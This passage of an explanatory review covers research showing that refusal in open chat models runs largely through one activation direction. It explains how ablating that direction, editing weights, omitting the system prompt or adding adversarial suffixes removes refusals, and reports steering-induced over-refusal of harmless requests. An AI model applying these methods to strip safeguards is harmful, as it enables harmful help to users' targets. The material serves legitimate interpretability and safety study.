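# Refusal controlled by a single activation direction across kinds of harm

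## What refusal training does and how a direction inside a model is tested

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests and hold a conversation. Part of this training teaches the model to refuse some requests. It should refuse to help with a fraud, a piece of malware or a chemical weapon, but still explain how fraud law works. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that in each of thirteen open models, whose weights anyone can download, one direction in the model's internal activations controlled refusal across ten kinds of harmful request. This result raises the question of whether refusal training in general leaves a model with a separate safeguard for each kind of harm or with a single safeguard on which all the others depend.

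### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers then post-train it, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, and the example for a harmful prompt is a refusal or some other safe response. In preference training, it learns from replies to the same prompt that a person or another model has compared. For a harmful prompt, a refusal is typically judged better than a reply that helps.

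*Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on an open model family from Meta, gives one of the fuller accounts of refusal training. Annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe replies in three broad risk categories: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice, such as medical or legal. They then wrote the safe reply the model should give. After only a few thousand of these demonstrations, the team switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the model had generalised from them quickly and often wrote more detailed safe replies than the annotators had. Annotators now compared several replies to a prompt and picked the safest. The team trained a separate reward model on those choices and used its scores to train the chat model further. The team also generated replies with a safety instruction in front of the prompt,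 then trained the model to give the same replies without it.

Recent recipes are larger but follow a similar order. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model, describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the first two stages and reports that they contain 2.1 million examples and 150 thousand preference pairs, respectively. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (roughly 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (roughly 1.5%).

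In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how the share of unsafe answers changed across training stages in the 7-billion-parameter version of this model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, a judge model rated 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe, against 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning raised the rate, which was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and was 9.8% after reinforcement learning. All of the improvement in this model therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, and the later stages reversed a little of it.

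None of these stages specifies how the model should produce a refusal internally. Developers sort their prompts by kind of harm, but the training signal depends only on the reply, and a good refusal of a fraud request looks much like a good refusal of a weapons request. A model could therefore score well with either one mechanism for every kind of harm or several separate ones, and researchers have to look inside it to find out which it has.

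### The residual stream and the end of the prompt

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in a modern model is a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector twice. First an attention block adds information that it gathers from this token and all earlier ones. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, adds the result of a computation on the token's own vector. For the token at position i:

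mid-layer xᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next layer's xᵢ = mid-layer xᵢ + MLP(mid-layer xᵢ)

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it.

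Chat models also take input in a fixed format, the chat template, which consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction itself, a marker that closes the turn and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The tokens after the instruction are a good place to look for refusal. Because attention runs only backwards, they are the first tokens at which the model has the entire request available, and they come just before the first word of the reply. They are also identical for every request, so if the activation at the last template token differs between a question about baking and a question about malware, the difference must come from the request.

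### Estimating a direction, removing it and adding it

Researchers often assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers in an activation. Under this assumption, an activation has a larger component along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. The simplest way to estimate such a direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

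For example, suppose the average activation is (4, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points the same way and has length 1.

Directional ablation removes whatever an activation x has along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x is the dot product, which measures how far x extends along r. If x = (5, 0, 2), then r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3. Three times r is (1.8, 2.4, 0), and subtracting it from x leaves x' = (3.2, −2.4, 2). The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The second number changed even though it started at zero, because r is a mixture of the first two numbers. For the same reason, deleting one entry from the list would not generally remove the direction. The third number stays the same because it plays no part in r.

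Activation addition instead adds the full difference vector, (3, 4, 0), to x. This gives (8, 4, 2) and raises the component along r from 3 to 8, an increase of 5, which is the length of the difference vector.

Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and every token, so that no later layer could write the direction back into the stream, and applied addition at a single layer. In the toy example, the average component along r is 1.4 for harmless requests and 6.4 for harmful ones. Ablation sets both to zero, so it does not give harmful requests the same activations as unmodified harmless ones. It also slightly changes the activations for harmless requests, and an experimenter has to check that this does no damage.

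### Needed, enough, or merely readable

Ablation tests whether a model needs the direction to refuse. If a model that normally turns down harmful requests stops doing so once the direction is removed, its refusals depended on that direction. Addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. If a model refuses a harmless request once the vector is added, the vector can cause a refusal with no harmful content in the prompt. Neither result implies the other, because refusal might require the direction along with something else, or the direction might be only one of several ways to cause it.

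Each test can mislead. If an intervention damages a model so badly that it can't produce sensible sentences, the model will also stop refusing, so a fall in refusals is weak evidence that a direction controls refusal unless the model otherwise behaves normally. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, include this requirement in their definition of a refusal direction. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse without changing its behaviour on harmless ones, and the probability of refusal should rise steadily as the experimenter adds more of the vector. More than one direction may meet both conditions.

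The tests also don't show what concept the direction represents. Harmful and harmless requests differ in at least two ways, in their harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them, and difference-in-means picks up both. Arditi and colleagues therefore use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and allow that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that has a simple name.

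A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, such as whether the request is harmful. It is a weaker test than either intervention because it changes nothing in the model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses refusal directions in roughly this way, setting a threshold for each of five models. The AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.91 and 0.96. Scores that high show that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

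### Scoring the replies

Researchers usually summarize an experiment by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. This rate depends on what counts as a harmful answer. A simple method searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts a reply that contains none of them as a success for the attack. Another method, which takes more compute, has a second model judge the reply's content. Arditi and colleagues report both a refusal score based on a list of phrases and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, an open classifier for harmful text.

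Checking replies for refusal phrases can be a poor way to measure harm, because a reply without an apology may still contain nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 1,361 replies to forbidden prompts, had five people rate how far each one gave harmful help, and compared automatic scorers with the median human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average. It also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.394 against the human ranking. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to judge such replies, was off by 0.013 on average and had a rank correlation of 0.819. Their own scorer gives any refusal a zero and scores other replies by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing they are. A vague or incoherent reply therefore scores about as low as a refusal.

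Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a starker disagreement between scoring methods when they tested an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages. Across 150 combinations of request and model, phrase matching counted 144 successes (96.0%), while a judge that assessed content counted 4 (2.7%). They read the final replies for one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, which is plainly not a harmful answer. The study did not validate its content judge against human ratings, so the 2.7% figure is also unverified.

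Newer training methods make the absence of a refusal a weaker sign of harm. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI moved from a binary choice between full compliance and refusal to a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, can answer a borderline request with general information and leave out the dangerous detail. A phrase list may well count such a reply as a broken safeguard. A reasoning model may also write out harmful help while it reasons and then refuse in its final answer, so Latif and colleagues score the visible reasoning separately. They also do not count a missing answer as a refusal.

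A model that refuses everything has a low attack success rate, so researchers also measure over-refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave several open models 200 plain English requests from HarmBench. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to none of them, Qwen3.5-27B to 0.5%, Gemma-4-31B to 6.5% and Llama-3.3-70B to 13.0%. In the same study, GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of matched harmless requests, and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%. The true over-refusal rates may be lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The baseline rate of harmful answers matters for any ablation experiment, because ablation has less refusal to remove from a model that already answers 13% of harmful requests.

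Benchmarks sort their requests by harm category, but the categories differ between benchmarks. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and disinformation, but none specifically for weapons. The part of HarmBench that Arditi and colleagues used has 159 requests in six categories, one of which combines chemical and biological weapons with drugs. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, also in six categories. An average over all categories can hide whether an intervention works on every kind of harm. If ten categories are the same size and an intervention succeeds on 90% of requests, it may have failed on every request in one category and succeeded on all the others, or it may have succeeded on most requests in all ten.

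### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a model has ten safeguards, one per harm category, and each fails in 5% of trials. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten trillion trials (0.05¹⁰). If all ten depend on one component and fail only when it fails, they fail together in 5% of trials. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same comparison in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the techniques are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

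Their techniques all guard against the same danger, so one can catch what another misses. Safeguards for different harms don't back each other up in this way, since a working safeguard against fraud doesn't help when the one against weapons fails. Separate safeguards are therefore not better in every respect. If each safeguard has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten independent safeguards fails is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single shared one. The average number of harms left unprotected is 0.5 in both cases, but independent safeguards are much less likely to all fail at once.

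A small amount of sharing is enough to undo that protection. If a common cause knocks out all ten safeguards in one trial in a hundred, the probability of total failure is at least 1%, about a hundred billion times what it would be if the safeguards were fully independent. An attacker who knows of a shared component can also target it deliberately, and the 5% figure is then a poor guide to how often the safeguards will fail. Ablation imitates such an attack. The researcher deliberately disables one candidate component and counts how many harm categories lose their refusals.

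## The 2024 experiment on thirteen open models

Before studying the refusal direction, the team searched for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that together produce a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a preview that the same researchers posted two months before the paper, reports that standard methods gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how refusal works. They then asked the coarser question of whether harmful requests of many kinds all lead to one intermediate signal, something like "should refuse", that puts the model into a refusing mode for the rest of its reply.

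If a single activation direction controls every refusal, directional ablation should stop the model from refusing anything, and activation addition should make it refuse harmless requests.

Other researchers had already steered refusal with directions, and after a discussion in the comments, the team edited the preview to clarify which parts were new. Zou and colleagues (2023) had extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, and adding it raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues (2023) had used a refusal direction to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but found it ineffective at stopping refusals in free-form replies. The new result was that removing one direction stopped free-form refusals in every model the team tried. Arditi and colleagues published the full paper later in 2024 at NeurIPS,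 a large machine-learning conference.

### Models, requests and the choice of a direction

The thirteen models come from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). Arditi and colleagues classify the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning on example replies, and the Gemma and Llama models as also aligned by preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between replies. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one developer's recipe or on whether a model had preference training.

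The team found a separate direction for each model. They took 128 harmful instructions from existing research collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They then computed the difference in mean activation between the two sets at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. Each difference is a candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates.

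To choose among the candidates, the team used a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They chose the direction whose ablation reduced refusal the most, provided that it came from the first 80% of the model's layers, that adding it pushed the model towards refusing harmless instructions, and that ablating it left the model's predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. The last condition guards against directions that stop refusals merely by damaging the model. At this stage the team measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with a token that typically opens a refusal, rather than scoring full replies. This measure is quick to compute and only roughly related to harm.

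The team tested each chosen direction on requests they had not used to select it, which kept the choice among many candidates from inflating the results. The procedure keeps only the best-performing direction for each model, so it can show that a single direction is enough to disable refusal but not that it is the only one that can. Wollschläger and colleagues later found several directions that disable refusal.

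### Removing the direction and adding it

The main ablation test used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The paper plots most of its results as bars without printing the values, but it gives them for Llama-3 8B. Before ablation, 95 of this model's 100 replies contained a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 rated 97 as safe. After ablation, one reply contained a refusal phrase, and Llama Guard 2 rated 15 as safe. Refusals also fell in the other twelve models.

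The two scores for Llama-3 8B differ by 14 replies that contained no stock refusal but that the classifier still rated as harmless. Some may be refusals in unusual words, some may be too vague to help anyone, and some may answer requests to which even a direct answer is not very harmful. The safety score is the better guide to harm, but Llama Guard 2 only sorts replies into safe and unsafe and does not rate how useful an unsafe reply would be to someone who wanted to act on it. The drop in the safety score from 97 to 15 shows that ablation changed the content of the replies as well as stopping the model from writing "I'm sorry".

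In the opposite test, the team added the full difference vector at a single layer while each model responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse them. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* gives examples from Gemma 7B. When asked for five books about machine learning, the model declined on the grounds that a list would be unethical and that machine learning can serve malicious purposes. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification is addictive and has no place in teaching. Both replies treated a harmless topic as dangerous, so the vector may represent something closer to "this is harmful" than to "refuse". Later experiments investigate this possibility by separating harmfulness from refusal.

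The addition test is in one respect stronger in the preview than in the final paper. In the preview, the team chose each direction only for its ability to stop refusals, then found that the same direction could also cause them. In the final paper, the team only chose directions that had already shown some ability to cause refusals, so the test partly confirms, on new requests, a property the team had selected for.

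The preview also includes a principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. From the middle layers of Gemma 7B onwards, the first axis alone separated harmful from harmless instructions, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference-in-means. The researchers took this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but it is probably weaker than that, and the interventions are better evidence. When two contrasting sets of prompts are mixed, the contrast between them will often be the largest source of variation, and the remaining axes could contain several smaller signals that also affect refusal.

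### What an average over ten categories can show

JailbreakBench has ten requests in each of its ten harm categories, but Arditi and colleagues report only the total, even in the appendices. They don't break down the results for HarmBench's six categories there or in the main text either. The paper therefore supports a claim about every kind of harm only indirectly.

For Llama-3 8B, however, the total limits what could have happened in each category. Only one of the 100 replies still contained a refusal phrase, so nine of the ten categories had no recognisable refusals left and the tenth had one. The safety score is less conclusive, because the fifteen safe replies could include all ten from a single category. The model might therefore have kept giving harmless answers in that category while giving mostly harmful ones in the others. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the printed numbers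 don't exclude it.

There is a second reason to take the pooled result seriously. Suppose a model had a separate refusal direction for each of ten harm categories, all at right angles to one another and equally strong. A difference-in-means over a mixture of harmful requests would point along the average of the ten. Ablating that average would barely touch any one of them, because each category's own direction makes up only a tenth of the average's squared length, so 90% of the signal along that direction would survive. More generally, if every pair of category directions has cosine similarity c (0 at right angles, 1 when identical), the share of each category's signal that survives along its own direction is

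0.9 × (1 − c)

With c = 0.5, this is 45%, and with c = 0.9 it is 9%. A model with ten fully separate directions should therefore have kept most of its refusals, but the models in this study did not. If category directions exist, they probably overlap a great deal.

This argument is incomplete because refusal may have a threshold. If a model stops refusing once the signal falls by half, moderate overlap would be enough to explain the result. The team also estimated each direction from a mixture of harms and did not test whether a direction estimated only from fraud requests would remove refusals of requests about weapons. Such a test would give much more direct evidence on whether the safeguards are separate.

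### What else changed in the models

The team compared the original and modified models on standard tests, because the fall in refusals would mean little if ablation made a model generally worse. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA has questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

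| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes are small and go in both directions, as expected from noise. Arditi and colleagues report that all the modified models except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original scores. Ablation doesn't seem to impair the models' ability to answer science questions or do arithmetic.

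Unlike the other tests, TruthfulQA showed a drop in accuracy for every model in the table. The paper notes that the test comes close to topics that models refuse to discuss, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, and that Yang and colleagues (2023) saw a similar drop after removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the direction affects more than whether a model answers or refuses, since a model can answer a question about a conspiracy theory and still get it right. The losses are small, at one to three and a half points, but they suggest that the direction also has some influence on how a model treats dubious claims.

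The researchers used several measures of the models' general coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way. They also measured how well the modified models predicted ordinary text. Ablation harmed these predictions less than subtracting the vector from every activation did. Subtraction shifts all activations by the same amount, even on harmless requests where little of the direction was present, whereas ablation removes only the part of each activation that lies along the direction.

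Anyone with a model's weights can make the same change permanent by editing them. The preview argued that publishing this added no new risk, since people could already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, and every model in the study had a publicly available base version with no safety training. The method has become popular. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models, as models modified this way are usually called, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The report also cites research showing that they outnumber models on the site whose safeguards people removed by other means. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, but that figure covers a wider set of labels and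 isn't directly comparable.

These counts measure uploads of modified models, not how many people use them or for what, and several uploads may be versions of the same model. They also can't show what would have happened without the paper, since people who wanted an unrestricted model might have used fine-tuning instead.

### The effect of a system prompt

The clearest evidence that the direction does not fully control refusal comes from HarmBench. Its rules call for each model's default system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation. Someone who has the weights can leave this prompt out, so Arditi and colleagues tested the modified models with and without it. The table shows the attack success rate over 159 requests.

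| Modified model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Without a system prompt, all six modified models gave harmful answers to most of the requests. With the system prompt, the Llama-2 models again gave mostly safe replies. The 13B model answered 11 requests harmfully with the prompt and 97 without it, even though its refusal direction had been removed in both conditions. The prompt did not give the Qwen models comparable protection, and two of the three answered slightly more requests harmfully with it than without it.

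The gap also affects how ablation compares with other attacks. On the Qwen models, ablation did about as well as a method that optimises a separate piece of text for each request. On the Llama-2 models with their default prompt, that method did better.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model at length to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says little more than that the model is a helpful assistant. A model that has lost its trained tendency to refuse may still be able to follow an instruction to avoid harm, just as it follows an instruction to write in French. If wording were the whole explanation, a strict prompt should protect a modified Qwen model about as well as a modified Llama-2 model. Further tests with system prompts, reported in an appendix, suggest that the prompt's content alone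 does not explain the difference. The two families apparently also differ in how they respond to such an instruction, and the paper does not establish why.

Zheng and colleagues (2024), cited in the preview, offer one possible mechanism. They found in several open models that safety prompts hardly change the separation between harmful and harmless inputs, but shift activations along a different direction that influences refusal more directly. If Llama-2's default prompt works this way, ablating a direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests could leave part of the prompt's effect on refusal intact. This would fit the numbers, but the experiment on thirteen models did not test it.

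The Llama-2 result shows that a model can lose its refusal direction and still turn down most harmful requests, so the direction was not the only thing that could produce a safe reply. The remaining protection comes from one general instruction in the prompt rather than separate safeguards for each harm, so deleting the prompt removes it for every kind of harm at once.

### An attack that works through the prompt

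An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to stop the model from refusing. Unlike ablation, it doesn't require access to the inside of the model. Arditi and colleagues examined whether such a suffix affects the same refusal direction, using one model, Qwen 1.8B, and one suffix that worked on many different requests.

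The researchers compared the model's activations on harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix appended, and with random text of the same length appended. The component along the refusal direction was high for the requests alone and remained high with random text, but fell to roughly the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. Extra text alone therefore did not cause the drop.

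The team then traced part of the cause to a small number of attention heads that contribute most of the signal along the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the tokens of the harmful instruction. When the suffix was present, they attended mostly to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the direction dropped.

This finding matters because nobody designed the suffix with the refusal direction in mind. The search that produced it rewarded only the model's output, yet the suffix suppressed the same direction that the researchers had found by averaging activations. Ablation is an artificial intervention, so it could in principle disable refusal through a quirk that never comes up in ordinary use. The suffix result makes this less likely, but the evidence is limited to a single suffix tested on the smallest of the thirteen models. The researchers don't claim to fully explain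 how such attacks work, and the experiment can't show that other suffixes, or attacks written in ordinary language, suppress the same direction.

### How far the claim reaches

The team also measured the directions they had estimated in chat models in the corresponding base models, which had not gone through refusal training. The directions separated harmful from harmless instructions there in much the same way. Refusal training may therefore use a distinction that the model had already learned from ordinary text, instead of building a new signal. That would make it less surprising that models from five families, with different training recipes, all ended up with a similar direction.

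Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof that each model has a direction that meets both tests. They say their method for finding it relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best one, so a cleaner direction may exist. If some refusals remain in a model, the cause could as easily be a poor estimate of the direction as a second safeguard. Either could explain the 15 safe replies from Llama-3 8B and the roughly one quarter of HarmBench requests that the modified Qwen models still didn't answer harmfully.

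The study also makes no claim about what the direction means. Every request that the models were supposed to refuse was harmful, but chat models also decline for other reasons, such as lacking the information or being unable to perform the task. Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026) examined such cases in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* and found that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

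The team did not test proprietary models, because the method requires access to activations, or open models above 72 billion parameters. They warned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for later ones with different training. Other researchers have since repeated the estimate under new conditions. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* covers 14 languages, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that ablation makes all twelve models it tested more vulnerable.

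## Fifty-five kinds of harm examined one by one

The experiment on thirteen models pooled all its harmful requests, both to estimate each direction and to score the result. Testing whether fraud, hate speech and weapons share a representation requires sorting the requests by kind and studying each kind separately. Most researchers who have done this used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories with five subcategories each. Its "economic harm" category, for example, covers financial fraud, intellectual-property theft, market manipulation, employment scams and investment scams.

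Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of the 55 subcategories of harm, from racial hate to weapons. Each probe multiplies an activation by a list of weights to estimate the probability that the text belongs to its subcategory. These weights form a direction in activation space, so the 55 probes give 55 directions at each layer.

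For each subcategory, the team trained a probe to distinguish ten CatQA questions from ten harmless Alpaca prompts, using the same harmless prompts every time. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated most of the work on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They trained the probes on the output of the attention blocks rather than the residual stream, because the probes did slightly better there. On held-out data from the same sources, accuracy averaged about 90% and hardly varied between subcategories. When the team combined the 55 probes and tested them on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems, accuracy averaged only 65% in the Llama model.

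### Fifty-five labels on nearly one line

The 55 harm directions lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they could all be independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. The rank of the set is the smallest number of directions that can be mixed to produce all 55. For example, if every harm direction were a mixture of one direction for deception and one for violence, the set would have rank two. Phishing might be nearly all deception, assault nearly all violence, and kidnapping for ransom some of each.

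Directions estimated from real data never line up perfectly, so Shah and colleagues measured an effective rank. This is the number of lines, each at right angles to the others and chosen to capture as much as possible, that together account for a given share of the directions' total squared length. Take four invented directions:

fraud (5, 1, 0), malware (5, −1, 0), hate (5, 0, 1), weapons (5, 0, −1)

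Each of the four directions has squared length 26, which makes 104 in total. The first coordinate accounts for 100 of this, or 96%. At a threshold of 95%, the effective rank is therefore 1, even though the directions all differ and their exact rank is 3.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 55 directions had an effective rank of 1 at the 95% threshold in every layer except the second to last. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen model, where the effective rank reached 1 only at lower thresholds.

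The small variation that remained among the directions did not follow CatQA's categories. The team grouped the directions by similarity and compared these groups with the 11 official ones, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The score averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. This test gives no evidence that the direction for racial hate is closer to the one for religious intolerance than to the one for tax planning, which CatQA also lists as a harm.

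The activations, however, contain at least a second shared direction that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. When the team removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, mean accuracy in the Llama model fell only from about 90% to 87%. The new directions were also mostly alike, with an effective rank of 1 in every layer once the threshold dropped to 84%. How much information survives such a removal depends on the method. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that after removing one harm direction, a refitted classifier had an average AUC of 0.598 with one way of extracting activations and 0.780 with another, where 0.5 is chance.

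### The problem of a shared comparison set

All 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, and this alone would make the directions somewhat similar. The effect is easiest to see with difference-in-means, where each direction is a category's average minus the same harmless average. Suppose the 55 category averages and the harmless average all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each difference then has squared length 2, and any two have a dot product of 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even though the categories have nothing in common. A single line would capture 51% of the total squared length of the 55 differences.

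That is well short of 95%. Reaching it would require the part shared by all the directions to be about four times as long as the part specific to each category. The shared part may well be harmfulness, but it could also include any other difference between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions, such as phrasing or typical subjects.

In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace followed seven harm categories through the training of Olmo 3 7B, with 1,000 harmful prompts per category and Alpaca prompts for comparison. Their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early scores in some categories, so the wording must have accounted for much of that early success.

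Shah and colleagues' probes show similar signs. For several probes, they listed the ten words in a collection of web text that triggered the probe most strongly. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, share nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". It is not obvious why a common harm signal would respond to any of these words.

One remedy is to compare two categories directly, without using harmless prompts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) did this in Gemma-2-9B with harmful and self-referential prompts, both of which the model refuses, and a classifier separated them perfectly. Shah and colleagues report no such comparison between kinds of harm. Maruyama and Pace's results also suggest some caution about a rank of 1. Their seven directions overlapped but remained distinct, with violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs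 and weapons close together and privacy furthest away.

### Reducing harmful output without removing refusal

Shah and colleagues tested whether ablating their directions could reduce harmful replies. They ablated either all 55 directions or only the dominant one, the single line that best fits the whole set. They then gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, had Llama Guard 3 judge the replies, and measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

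| Model | Directions removed | Safe replies | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 89% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All 55 | 91% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dominant one | 91% | 60% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 92% | 61% |
| Qwen2-7B | All 55 | 94% | 63% |
| Qwen2-7B | Dominant one | 92% | 62% |

Ablation changed very little. A difference of two points is two replies out of 100, and the MMLU scores for the Llama model moved by four or five points in opposite directions, so small differences in this table probably mean nothing. Removing one direction in the thirteen-model experiment made most of Llama-3 8B's replies unsafe, but removing 55 directions here left the model as safe as before. The model could therefore refuse without whatever these probes detect.

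Refusal could still depend on the harm signal. The team intervened at only five layers, so other layers could have supplied the same information, and the retrained probes had already shown that directions other than the removed ones also carried it.

Steering had a much larger effect. By shifting activations along the dominant direction, the team raised the Llama model's share of safe replies to as much as 100%, with a minor loss on MMLU. Steering greatly reduced harmful replies from the Qwen model but did not eliminate them. The team also tested steering against AutoDAN, an attack that improves a prompt over many rounds. Steering lowered the attack's success rate on the Llama model from 94% to 50%, but the attack succeeded every time on the Qwen model with or without steering.

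It is unclear why steering worked. The formula subtracts the dominant direction, which moves the model away from harm only if that direction points towards harm. The method that finds the direction fixes only a line, and which end counts as "harmful" is arbitrary unless the researcher checks. In Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace found that pushing activations towards harm made the model refuse far more often, sometimes almost always, while pushing them away reduced refusals only modestly. The Llama model may therefore have become safer because it treated even harmless prompts as harmful and refused more. Llama Guard counts a refusal as safe, and MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so the published scores can't show whether this happened.

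The study is evidence that a model represents many kinds of harm in much the same way. It did not switch refusal off, and its results are compatible with either one refusal mechanism for all these harms or several that respond to the same signal.

### Suppressing refusal in seven categories

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to switch refusal off one category at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks an activation down into many learned features, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. It can reveal components that a single direction would blend together. The team studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and kept only the CatQA categories in which the model refused more than 80% of requests. The seven that qualified were illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence,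 physical harm, economic harm, fraud, and adult content. They dropped malware, political campaigning, privacy violation and tailored financial advice.

For each category, the team listed the latents that contributed most to refusal. Seven latents in Gemma (about a third of each list) and ten in Llama (about half) appeared on the lists for all seven categories. The team then suppressed either these common latents or the category-specific ones, held the others at their original values, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the replies.

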